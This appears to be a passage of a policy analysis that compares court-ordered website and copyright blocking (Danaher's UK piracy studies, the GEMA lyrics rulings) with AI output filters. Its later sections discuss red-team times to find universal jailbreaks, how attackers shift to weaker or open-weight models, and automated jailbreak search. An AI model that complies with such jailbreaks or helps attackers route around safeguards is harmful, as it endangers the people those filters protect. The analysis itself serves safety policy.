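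The Court repeated that a filter would violate freedom of expression if it might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. Platforms also don't have to block an upload if they would need to independently assess whether it is lawful. If someone quotes from a film in a review, for instance, the copyright holder may have to complain first. Users must be able to contest a block and have a human review it.

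Under the judgment, a platform only has to make its best efforts to prevent infringing uploads, but the Court read the protection of lawful uploads as a duty of result. This is almost the reverse of the Dutch order against Grok, which imposes a duty of result for preventing images and doesn't mention requests that xAI wrongly refuses.

Even so, the Court did not say what error rate would be adequate. The Advocate General, Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, thought a tool with a significant rate of false positives should be ruled out, but he gave no number. The filter in the base-rate example lets through 99.5% of harmless requests, yet 98% of its blocks are wrong. A provider would call the filter adequate because of the first figure, a critic would disagree because of the second, and the judgments do not settle which figure counts.

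### How far the cases apply to an AI provider

These rulings concern filters that courts or legislators impose, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mainly binds public authorities, so the rulings don't directly limit how strict Anthropic may choose to be. A company whose model refuses to discuss proteins may lose customers, but it doesn't obviously violate anyone's Charter rights. The rulings matter when the law requires a filter. The EU's ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes in effect requires one for general image generators.

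Even then, the ban on general monitoring probably doesn't help a provider that filters its own model. The ban protects companies that carry or store what other people write, such as Scarlet, which would otherwise have had to inspect messages it only delivered. An AI provider already has to process every prompt to answer it, so running a classifier adds little intrusion. Keeping the prompts for human reviewers, or linking them to a passport, adds much more.

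The free-expression argument still applies to AI outputs, but it is weaker than for uploads. A chatbot's refusal doesn't stop anyone from sharing work they have already made, as blocking an upload does, and the user can often find the answer elsewhere. But freedom of expression in EU law includes the freedom to receive information, which is why the kino.to judgment protected internet users who only wanted to reach lawful sites. Many users whose requests are refused also want to make something of their own, such as a novel or a repair to their software. A single refusal is a small loss, but the losses add up if every leading provider refuses the same questions.

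The requirement to distinguish adequately transfers best to AI filters, because they have the same difficulty that the Court identified in copyright filters. An AI classifier can recognise a software exploit but not the client's permission to use it, just as copyright software can recognise a film clip but not always a parody. Under the approach in the Polish case, a filter required by law should block clear cases and allow doubtful ones until someone complains. A legal duty to use a margin as wide as Fable's, which blocks requests that are only possibly harmful, would be hard to defend under that approach.

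A platform that wrongly lets through a pirated song can take it down the next day, but nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen. Blocking doubtful requests first is therefore much easier to justify for weapons than for most software repairs.

The right to human review would also cost AI providers less than it sounds. If users contested one in ten of the 50,000 wrongful blocks each day, and each complaint took five minutes to review, a service with 10 million daily requests would need about 417 hours of review a day, or roughly 52 full-time reviewers. Responding quickly enough would be harder, because a programmer stuck at midnight needs an answer within minutes.

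## Why a website can be listed and a generated output cannot

An internet provider that blocks a pirate site under a court order doesn't have to judge what is lawful, because the court has already found that the site infringes copyright and named it in the order. Nobody can give an AI provider a complete list of outputs to block, because the text or picture doesn't exist until a user asks for it. The *UPC Telekabel Wien* test, which accepts blocks that seriously discourage users without stopping all of them, comes from a case in which the court could name the site. When the material can't be named in advance, some of the test's leniency is harder to justify and some is easier.

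### What an address gives a court

Bird & Bird's *DNS blocking in practice*, a law firm's account of a German case about the site livetv.sx, lists three main ways to block a site: by DNS or IP address, as in the kino.to case, and by URL. A DNS block affects only the internet provider's own lookups of the site's name, so other DNS services can still find the site. A URL block can stop a single page, but the provider has to see which page the user wants, and most sites now encrypt that information. The *Study on Dynamic Blocking Injunctions in the European Union* (2021) found that DNS and IP blocks were the most common, and that court orders specified the method in most of the countries it covered.

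A website has an address, so a judge knows exactly what the provider has to block. Anyone can check the block by trying to open the site. The judge can also count the lawful pages at that address that the order would also block. The usual ways around a block, such as switching to another DNS service or using a VPN, are well known, so the judge can take them into account before making the order.

As the FirstRow order showed, courts and copyright holders can get the count badly wrong. CCIA Europe's *Fighting Piracy Without Breaking the Internet* (2026), a paper from a technology industry lobby, objects that one IP block can disrupt hundreds of unrelated sites. TorrentFreak's *Did a Court Really Authorize Internet Service Providers to Block Cloudflare?* reports that the Spanish football league and the provider Telefónica blocked Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites, despite repeated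 warnings about the damage. It adds that no country requires full transparency about blocking, so people can test a site they suspect is on a list but may not be able to read the list. Still, a shopkeeper whose website is blocked can show a judge exactly what the block removed, whereas someone who gets a mistaken refusal from a chatbot can show only the question and guess at the answer.

### Orders that follow a site

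TorrentFreak reports that pirate sites in the Netherlands respond to ordinary blocks by taking new domain names or using proxies and mirrors, which are copies of the site at other addresses. When the anti-piracy group BREIN wanted to block two film sites, Lookmovie and Flixtor, it therefore asked for a dynamic order, which also covers addresses the sites use later. The internet provider KPN objected.

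Dynamic orders have nevertheless become common. Cullen International's *Dynamic blocking injunctions to fight against online piracy* (2023) found them in nine of thirteen European countries. Hughes explains in a Harvard law journal that copyright owners can add domain names, IP addresses and URLs to such an order with very little court procedure. *Website Blocking Injunctions in Flux* describes a faster version for live broadcasts, in which the copyright holder identifies new servers during a match and notifies the internet providers, and the blocks on old servers end after a set time. A paper for WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, argues that a blocking system has to be dynamic to keep up with the technology.

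A dynamic order is a little like an order about AI outputs, because it covers a kind of thing, namely any address where people can reach Lookmovie. But someone can easily tell whether an address belongs on the list by opening it and seeing whether it is the same site. At any given moment, there is still a definite list that others can check.

A court could similarly require a provider to block each reported jailbreak within a fixed time. This would help with prompts that people copy from forums. But a prompt is much easier to replace than a website. The operator of a pirate site has to set up a new address and get the audience to find it, while a chatbot user can reword a request in seconds. To block the rewordings as well, the provider has to work out what they have in common, which again means describing a class.

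### An output without an address

A chatbot's answer varies because the system usually chooses each token at random from several likely ones. If it had only two plausible choices at each of 100 tokens, it could produce

2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30

different answers. A court cannot list them, so it has to describe what they have in common, as the Amsterdam judge did by forbidding sexual images of Dutch residents who had not consented.

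The description often depends on consent, purpose or context, which the output doesn't reveal. A woman may make a revealing picture of herself, but her neighbour may not make the same picture of her. In the kino.to case, a court could consider such questions over several months and hear both sides. An AI provider has to answer them for each request, usually within a second or two, after hearing only from the user.

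Compliance is also much harder to check for an AI filter than for a website block. If an order names 500 websites, a tester can try all 500 in an afternoon. A tester can only try a sample of prompts on an AI filter, and another tester using different prompts may get a very different result. Two testers can also disagree about whether the order covers a particular picture. This makes it hard to punish a provider fairly for anything except clear failures.

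### What an AI provider controls

Unlike UPC, an AI provider makes the forbidden output itself. If it runs the model on its own servers, it also receives every request in readable form, can check the answer before delivering it, and can close the account of someone who keeps trying. None of this applies to an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. Closing accounts works less well when people can use a chatbot without an account.

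These powers are a good reason to hold a chatbot provider to a stricter standard than a company that only carries traffic. Someone who gets round a DNS block avoids the internet provider's equipment, so that provider may never learn about it. But every attempt to jailbreak a hosted chatbot has to pass through the chatbot provider's own filter, which gives the company a chance to stop each attempt and learn from the ones it misses.

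A provider can see a request without knowing whether it is lawful. If the law punished every mistake, the provider would protect itself by refusing anything doubtful. Blocking a website cuts off a fixed set of pages, but an AI filter with a wide safety margin can keep blocking new kinds of lawful work.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different requests. The provider's control justifies stricter demands when a request is plainly forbidden, because the provider had every opportunity to stop it. Some tolerance is justified when a request is ambiguous and the provider lacks the facts to judge it, though the provider can still ask for proof of consent or remove a function such as undressing strangers. The case for tolerance is weakest when a court can identify a particular file or text.

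### Known files

Some forbidden material can be listed by its content. Child-protection organisations list known abuse images as hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Changing one pixel completely changes an ordinary hash, so companies often use perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures similar codes. Two pictures count as the same if their codes differ by no more than a set number of bits.

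Even this kind of list needs a threshold. If a code has 64 bits, the list contains *N* pictures and the system tolerates *d* different bits, the chance that a random innocent picture matches something on the list is roughly

*N* × [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,*d*)] / 2^64,

where C(64,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 64. With a million listed pictures and a tolerance of eight bits, about one innocent picture in 3,600 would match. A tolerance of ten bits raises this to about one in 100. The formula treats codes as random, which real ones aren't, and a system with longer codes can make false matches far rarer. A person can also settle a suspected match by comparing the two pictures.

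An AI provider can use a hash list to remove known abuse images from its training data and to check the photographs that users upload. A newly generated image has no entry on the list, so the list does almost nothing to stop it. The list also doesn't help when someone uploads an ordinary holiday photograph and asks the model to undress the person in it.

### Identical and equivalent posts

In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the CJEU considered how far a court order to remove content can extend beyond exact copies. Glawischnig-Piesczek, who had led the Austrian Greens in parliament, asked Facebook to delete a comment about her, but Facebook did not respond. An Austrian court ordered Facebook to stop publishing photographs of her accompanied by the same allegations or "equivalent content". The Austrian Supreme Court considered the comment defamatory and referred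 the question of the order's reach to the CJEU.

The CJEU held that a court may order a host such as Facebook to remove identical and equivalent posts. The order can apply worldwide if international law allows. According to SCL's *Orders to remove or block social media content can have worldwide reach*, the order can cover an equivalent post only if the message is essentially unchanged and the post contains the elements that the order specifies. Any differences in wording must be small enough that the host can rely on automated tools and doesn't need to make its own assessment.

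ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, objected that automatic removal ignores context. A journalist who quotes the insult to criticise it would use the same name and accusation, so software might well remove the journalist's post along with the original. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that Facebook and digital rights activists found "equivalent" too vague, while others welcomed the ruling because it didn't require hosts to search and monitor everything.

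Under this approach, a court could order a chatbot's provider to block a specific false accusation against a named person, including obvious rewordings. The court would already have decided that the accusation was unlawful, so the provider would only have to recognise it. An order to block all defamation of that person would fail the conditions, because the provider would have to judge each new statement itself. Most of what AI filters are supposed to block is closer to the second case than the first.

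### Memorised song lyrics

Song lyrics are an exception, because a model can reproduce a text that a court can name. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine German songs, among them Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Its lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song, or for the chorus and then the verses. In some tests they used customised versions of the chatbot that were told to act as an expert on lyrics and had web search switched off. The answers contained long passages from several songs, and a chorus or verse from the others along with some invented lines.

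In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich regional court LG München I ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November. OpenAI may not output the nine texts in whole, in part or in altered form without GEMA's consent, and each breach can cost up to €250,000. Even very short passages are enough, since the court found that four lines of "Männer", 15 words in all, were original enough for copyright and recognisable in the answer despite the invented text around them.

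A memorised lyric behaves more like a file than like an ordinary output. The chance of getting a passage word for word is the product of the chances of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

GEMA argued that the probability of each token is often close to 100% for memorised text. At 99% per token, a 35-token passage comes out intact about 70% of the time. At 60%, which is still a confident prediction, it would come out intact about once in 60 million attempts. OpenAI can therefore expect the same lines to recur, and can compare each answer with the nine texts before the user sees it. The part of the order about altered versions is harder to comply with, because the filter then has to assess how much of a song is still recognisable.

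According to the judgment, researchers have found no way to rule out such outputs for every kind of input. The court made the order anyway, without an exception for reasonable measures. But German courts generally impose fines of this kind only if the company was at fault, so OpenAI could probably defend itself by showing that it had done what it could. The Amsterdam order against Grok sets a fixed penalty for each day of breach, so the Munich order may be more lenient toward a careful provider.

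OpenAI also argued that GEMA had provoked the answers by trying its prompts several times. The court accepted that responsibility might pass to a user who provokes an output, but not when the prompts are as simple as GEMA's. It refused to treat OpenAI like a hosting platform, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for the model's design. On this reasoning, a provider is responsible for what ordinary requests produce, but might not be responsible for the result of an elaborate jailbreak.

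The same chamber has since classed prompts containing full song lyrics as simple. DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reproduces the court's press release on a ruling of 31 July 2026 against Suno, a company whose AI system generates music. GEMA's side had entered the full original lyrics of six songs with their titles and the musical style, and got back recognisable versions of the music. Suno called these prompts complex and repeatedly refined, and blamed the user. The court called them simple and open-ended because they didn't specify melody, harmony or rhythm. That reasoning is fair, but a user who types in a complete lyric has gone well beyond a casual request.

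A better filter would not be enough to comply with the OpenAI judgment. The court held that the model itself contains unlawful copies of the lyrics, so OpenAI would be in breach even if the model never output them again. OpenAI told the court that current research offers no way to make a trained model unlearn a particular text. If this part of the judgment stands, OpenAI would have to get a licence or stop using those models. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* notes that the High Court in London took a different view of stored copies in a case about the image generator Stability AI.

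The judgment may be overturned. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported OpenAI's appeal in April and its objection that models learn statistical patterns and don't store copies. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, and there appears to have been no ruling since. Suno has said it will appeal too.

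The CJEU will soon address a related question in a Hungarian case about Google's Gemini. According to wallstreet-online's *KI-Chatbots können Urheberrecht verletzen*, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised in November 2026 that a chatbot can infringe a newspaper publisher's rights when it answers with material from the publisher's articles. On copying, he would ask whether the answer recognisably reuses an article's wording, so that readers have no reason to open the original, and whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, but if they follow it, courts will at least have an original text to compare with the answer.

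### What the EU's Code asks for

The copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) is milder than the Munich judgment. Signatories commit "to implement appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner" (quoted in COMMUNIA, 2025). COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that the final version has no separate measure against memorisation in the model.

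Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* adds that companies must forbid infringing uses in their terms and give copyright holders a contact point and a way to complain. The ban is easy to add but will stop few people who want song lyrics. The complaints process is more useful because a copyright holder can name the work, and the company can then add it to a list.

The Code only requires safeguards to be "proportionate", so its standard is close to the website-blocking test. A provider could presumably leave out a measure that cost far too much or blocked many lawful quotations. Providers can still be required to do a lot about memorised works, since comparing an answer with a list of named texts is cheap and fairly accurate. The requirement is much weaker for outputs that nobody has seen before, because the provider has nothing to compare them with.

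| | Website | Known file | Memorised work | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A named site and its current addresses | The hash of a file on a list | A named text or song, including recognisable parts | A class that the order describes |
| Check | Try to open the site | Compare the file with the list | Ask for the work and compare the answer with the original | Send sample prompts and judge each result |
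| Typical evasion | Another DNS service, a VPN or a mirror site | Altering the file until it no longer matches | Asking for the work in an altered or disguised form | Rewording the request or using a jailbreak |
| Collateral loss | Other sites at the same address, which people can count | Innocent files with similar hashes, which a person can review | Lawful quotations and parodies | Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, which people can only estimate |

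## Whether harder circumvention means less harm

Judges who accept imperfect website blocks and developers who accept imperfect AI filters both expect the effort of getting around them to make enough people give up. No one appears to have tested this directly for AI filters. Researchers have tested it for blocks on pirate websites, where the effect depended mostly on how many other sites people could still use.

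### Three rounds of blocking in Britain

*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of court-ordered blocking in Britain. The country's main internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, its most popular piracy site at the time, in May 2012. They blocked 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

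The data came from a company that pays people to let it record their web browsing. For 2014 the team had monthly records of 24,620 people over seven months. For the two earlier rounds, the company would release only averages for ten groups of users.

The blocks covered about 98% of the market, so the team had no unaffected group for comparison. It compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users instead. Someone who never visited these sites lost nothing, while someone who visited them every day lost a lot. If the two had been changing in parallel before the blocks and the heavy users then changed more, the blocks are the likely cause. In 2014, a person who had made *x* visits a month to the blocked sites increased their use of paid streaming sites, compared with a non-user, by a factor of about

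*e*^(0.0104*x*).

For someone who had made ten visits a month, that is an increase of about 11%.

| Round | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid legal sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site, 2012 | Fell 80–95% | Rose for torrent sites | Rose | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fell 80–90% | Fell for file-storage sites, but not for torrent sites | Rose | Rose about 8% |
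| 53 sites, 2014 | Fell 88% | Fell | No clear change | Rose 7–12% |

The blocks drastically reduced visits to the blocked sites in every round, but legal viewing rose only in the last two, and only slightly. In 2014, each affected person had 0.16 to 0.25 more legal sessions a month, or roughly one more film every four to six months.

The fall in other piracy in 2014 is less certain than the rise in legal viewing. Heavy users were already visiting unblocked pirate sites less before the blocks began, while legal viewing had shown no such trend. People chosen for heavy use in three particular months also tend to use less afterwards, even without blocks. Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of the blocks' effect on other piracy.

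The team followed users for only three months after each round, so the gains may have faded as people found new sites. Their centre also receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association, though the researchers say nobody outside the team had any control over the work.

### Why one block failed and many worked

Most users of The Pirate Bay could switch to other torrent sites. *Website Blocking Revisited* (Smith, Danaher and Telang, 2016) describes the effect of the 2012 block on total piracy as small. The visit counts suggest a larger effect. Among the site's heaviest users, the average person made about 220 fewer visits a month to The Pirate Bay and only about 22 more to other torrent sites. But one visit can lead to many downloads, and the study couldn't count downloads.

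Danaher and colleagues attribute the better results of 2013 and 2014 to the effort of finding another site and learning how it works. When providers block dozens of popular sites at once, they probably block a user's second and third choices too. The user then has to turn to an unfamiliar site and risk malware, and a paid service may seem like less trouble.

The blocks may also have worked by frightening people. Danaher and colleagues think this less likely, because frightened users would have avoided every kind of pirate site. In 2013, visits fell at unblocked sites that store pirated files but not at unblocked torrent sites. Some of the newly blocked sites had collected links to those stored files, and losing the links would produce this pattern. The argument is plausible, but the 2013 torrent figures are weak evidence because heavy users were already turning to the unblocked torrent sites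 before the blocks.

The rounds differed in the legal services available as well as in the number of sites. Netflix had launched in Britain only in January 2012, so people who lost access to The Pirate Bay that May had fewer convenient legal alternatives than people did two years later.

The same difficulty arose with kino.to, the site in the *UPC Telekabel Wien* case. After German police closed it in 2011, its users went to other pirate sites, new sites opened to replace it, and legal viewing did not increase, according to an earlier study that Danaher and colleagues summarise. Kino.to had only linked to films stored elsewhere, which remained available. When the authorities closed Megaupload, which stored the files itself, digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5%.

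Blocking more sites may bring smaller gains each time. Smith and colleagues suggest the remaining pirates may be more scattered or less willing to pay for anything.

### What courts accepted as proof

Courts approved blocks well before this evidence existed. *ISP blocking and filtering* (Lodder and Polter, 2017) examined how judges decided that a block was effective enough and found their reasoning shallow.

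In a 2013 case about music piracy, Mr Justice Arnold relied partly on evidence that an Italian order had cut The Pirate Bay's audience in Italy by 73%. In Britain, the site had dropped from 43rd to 293rd in a ranking of popular websites. Both figures measure use of the blocked site. Use of the blocked site also fell sharply in Danaher's 2012 data, but many users had moved elsewhere.

A year later, in a case about websites that infringed Cartier's trade marks, the court had better figures from earlier copyright blocks. British traffic to the blocked sites had fallen by 71.2%, while traffic to unblocked pirate sites had risen by 146%, more than twice the rise elsewhere. Traffic to the two groups together had grown by 10.6% in Britain and 51% in the rest of the world. If Britain would otherwise have followed the rest of the world, the blocks reduced the total by about 27%:

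1 − 1.106/1.51 ≈ 0.27.

That is respectable evidence of an effect, but the court treated a drop in visits to the targeted site as sufficient and did not require Cartier to show that blocking would reduce infringement overall.

The Dutch courts considered the same question in a case about The Pirate Bay. In 2014 an appeal court lifted the block on the site and said that a block is effective only if people infringe less or fewer people see the infringing material. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected this test in November 2015. It held that a block can be justified even if it doesn't end infringement, and that the anti-piracy group BREIN could start with one site and move on to others. It referred other questions to the CJEU before deciding the case.

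The appeal court seems to have been right about the facts, since users went elsewhere when Britain blocked the same site, and a Dutch study found no lasting fall in piracy. But the Supreme Court's step-by-step approach is also defensible, because Britain started by blocking single sites, and the blocks worked once courts had added many more. Blocking one site is therefore worthwhile mainly if courts go on to block others.

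Lodder and Polter conclude that the case law shows only which blocks are not wholly ineffective, not how effective a block has to be. They doubt that existing studies can settle this, because some count visits to the blocked site, others count visits to alternatives, and users behave differently between countries. They would prefer that copyright owners put more effort into legal services, which fits the British results, since displaced users needed legal services to switch to.

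### How long a red team needs

For AI systems, the nearest thing to this evidence is in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which records how long the Institute's expert red team took to find universal jailbreaks. With these jailbreaks, models gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would. On requests about biological misuse, the team needed 10 minutes for one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. It found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

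Jailbreak times vary just as much between subjects and companies. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the red team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Among the latest models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. The Institute found that, even within one subject, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

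Davies attributes the improvement to money and effort rather than to smarter models. In a public competition, models' scores on a hard science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. The Institute adds that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend because a strict filter annoys fewer people, which would help explain why biology is ahead.

The latest public figure, from spring 2026, is for hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, presumably from the same test. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the test, but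 the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

The six hours for hacking may not show an improvement over the 10 minutes Davies gave for subjects outside biology a few months earlier, because the models were different and his figure may not have covered hacking.

OpenAI has since reported progress by other measures. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement on the company's own set of attacks. The tests don't measure how many hours an outsider would need to find a new jailbreak.

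### What the hours leave out

The Institute cautions that its times may not indicate risk, because they don't measure whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. It expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". His team also invents better attacks whenever developers improve their defences, so an hour of its work in 2026 probably achieves more than an hour did in 2024. If so, safeguards have improved more than the times suggest.

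A more serious limitation is that the hours measure how long it takes to discover a jailbreak, and most attackers can copy one. The red team broke one model in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but the model that lasted seven hours required a new technique. Much of the 40-fold difference may therefore come from having to invent a jailbreak rather than look one up.

Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours to discover and 10 minutes to copy. If *n* people use it, the average time each of them spends is

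10 minutes + (420 minutes / *n*).

A person working alone spends over seven hours. Ten people who share the work spend 52 minutes each, and a thousand spend little more than 10 minutes each. So the effort that a safeguard imposes on most users depends on how quickly jailbreaks spread and how quickly developers fix them. OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which should stop old techniques from working again. But nobody appears to have published a measurement of how fast a new technique spreads.

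The hours also don't show how many attackers would give up. Expected harm depends on that number, and nobody appears to have published data on it. Danaher's team could observe what ordinary people did after a block. An equivalent study of AI would follow users after a refusal and record whether they stopped, reworded the request or opened another chatbot. Each provider could use its own logs to follow users who stayed, but it couldn't track anyone who left for a competitor.

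### Moving to another model

If a developer strengthens only its own filter, an attacker who fails with that model can try another, so the developer is in the same position as the British courts when they blocked only one site in 2012. The other models can be much easier to circumvent, as the spread from 30 minutes to five hours suggests. FAR.AI's tests also suggest this, since they found a universal jailbreak for Grok at a cost of roughly $100 to $200 but found none for Claude or GPT.

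An attacker who behaves sensibly will choose the model with the lowest total cost:

total effort = hours to get past the safeguards + extra hours of work because the model is weaker.

The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Hours to get past the safeguards | Extra hours of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best model, well guarded | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| A slightly weaker model, poorly guarded | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
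| An open-weight model | almost 0 | 20 | about 20 |

The attacker picks the second model and needs 2.5 hours. If the first developer doubles its 7 hours to 14, this attacker still needs only 2.5. If the second developer instead brings its safeguards up to 7 hours, its total rises to 9, so the attacker switches to the first model and needs 7 hours, 4.5 more than before.

Once both companies' filters take more than 20 hours to circumvent, the open-weight model limits how much harm any filter can prevent, because people can use that model instead. The Institute notes that people can cheaply remove even its trained refusals, and that nobody can repair the copies already downloaded. Removing dangerous material from the training data might help, since a model can't easily give instructions it never learned. The Institute has seen early evidence for this but says it is unclear how well it works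 in practice.

Open-weight models are also only four to eight months behind the best closed models, according to the Institute's report. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated a gap of about four months overall in May 2026, and the Institute estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks in July. An average gap can mislead in either direction, because an attacker needs a model good enough for one particular task. For some tasks, an open-weight model may have been good enough for years.

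### What the time is worth

If a capability reaches open-weight models four months after a closed model first has it, a filter on the closed model can delay misuse by about four months. The Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can use the capability, or prepare for it, before most attackers have it.

A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose that misuse causes harm at a steady rate *r* per month until defenders have adapted, which takes them *D* months from the closed model's release. An equally capable open-weight model appears after *L* months, and a share *s* of the attackers get past the filter before then. If *D* is at least as long as *L*, the total harm is

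*r* × (*sL* + *D* − *L*).

Without the filter it would be *r* × *D*. The results below assume a lag of four months, a filter that stops nine in ten attackers, and $10 million of harm a month.

| Time defenders need | Harm without the filter | Harm with the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $40 million | $4 million | 90% |
| 12 months | $120 million | $84 million | 30% |
| 5 years | $600 million | $564 million | 6% |

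The filter is equally good in all three rows, but it is most useful when defenders can act quickly. In cybersecurity they often can, by finding and repairing flaws before attackers exploit them. They need a capable model to do this, so a filter that also blocks their work lengthens *D* and wastes part of the time it gives them.

Preparing for a new biological threat can take years and may involve developing vaccines or stockpiling protective equipment. A four-month delay covers only a small part of that time, but preventing 6% of a very large expected harm may still justify an expensive filter. If defenders don't use the delay to prepare, the same harm happens four months later.

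Each model with new capabilities also starts a new buffer. Meanwhile, the filter on last year's capabilities gradually becomes less useful against anyone prepared to run an open-weight model, though it may still deter people who aren't.

### Casual users, persistent individuals and organised groups

The evidence for deterrence is best for casual users. Danaher's team found that visits to blocked sites, including visits by people who used VPNs, fell by 88% in 2014. Among people who had made one to five visits a month, the average fell from 1.9 to 0.5. Few people got round the blocks, although doing so was easy. The others stopped, paid, or used a pirate site that was still open.

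Casual chatbot users probably behave similarly, but they can switch more easily, because opening a second chatbot takes a minute and it works much like the first. A pirate could also turn to Netflix, whereas someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate has no lawful substitute. That person may give up or look for a worse app.

The Grok case hints that convenience matters. Undressing apps existed before X offered its users the same function through Grok, yet Grok's users made millions of sexualised images within days, by one estimate. Nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have used another app. But if even half acted on impulse, a filter that any expert could beat would have spared many people from appearing in such images.

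The evidence on persistent individuals is mixed, but not all of them got around the blocks. The heaviest pirates in the 2014 data, 122 people who had each made more than 50 visits a month, cut their visits to blocked sites by about four-fifths and to other pirate sites by about two-thirds. The heaviest group in 2013 made more visits to VPN sites but also watched more on paid services.

However, heavy use shows that many people want films, not necessarily that they are very determined to get them. Someone planning a poisoning has a stronger motive than someone who wants to watch a series for free. On the other hand, a novice with a long technical project needs many reliable answers, and hardly anyone who passed the first stage of Anthropic's public challenge passed every stage. Safeguards probably stop some of these novices, as long as no working jailbreak is public and no weaker model is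 good enough for the project. Account-level measures should help too, because repeated attempts leave a record. OpenAI makes Astra more cautious with accounts it considers higher-risk, though a determined user can open another account.

Nothing in this evidence suggests that present filters deter organised groups. A criminal gang or an intelligence service can afford seven hours of an expert's time, which would cost $2,100 at $300 an hour. Such a group can also automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to The Star, the Institute's red team sent thousands of automated prompts to one model that had refused a request, until the model gave a recipe for a lethal mixture.

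Davies thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. These adversaries can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no provider will see what they ask. A filter on a closed model can still keep the newest capabilities from them for a few months, unless they find or buy a jailbreak sooner.
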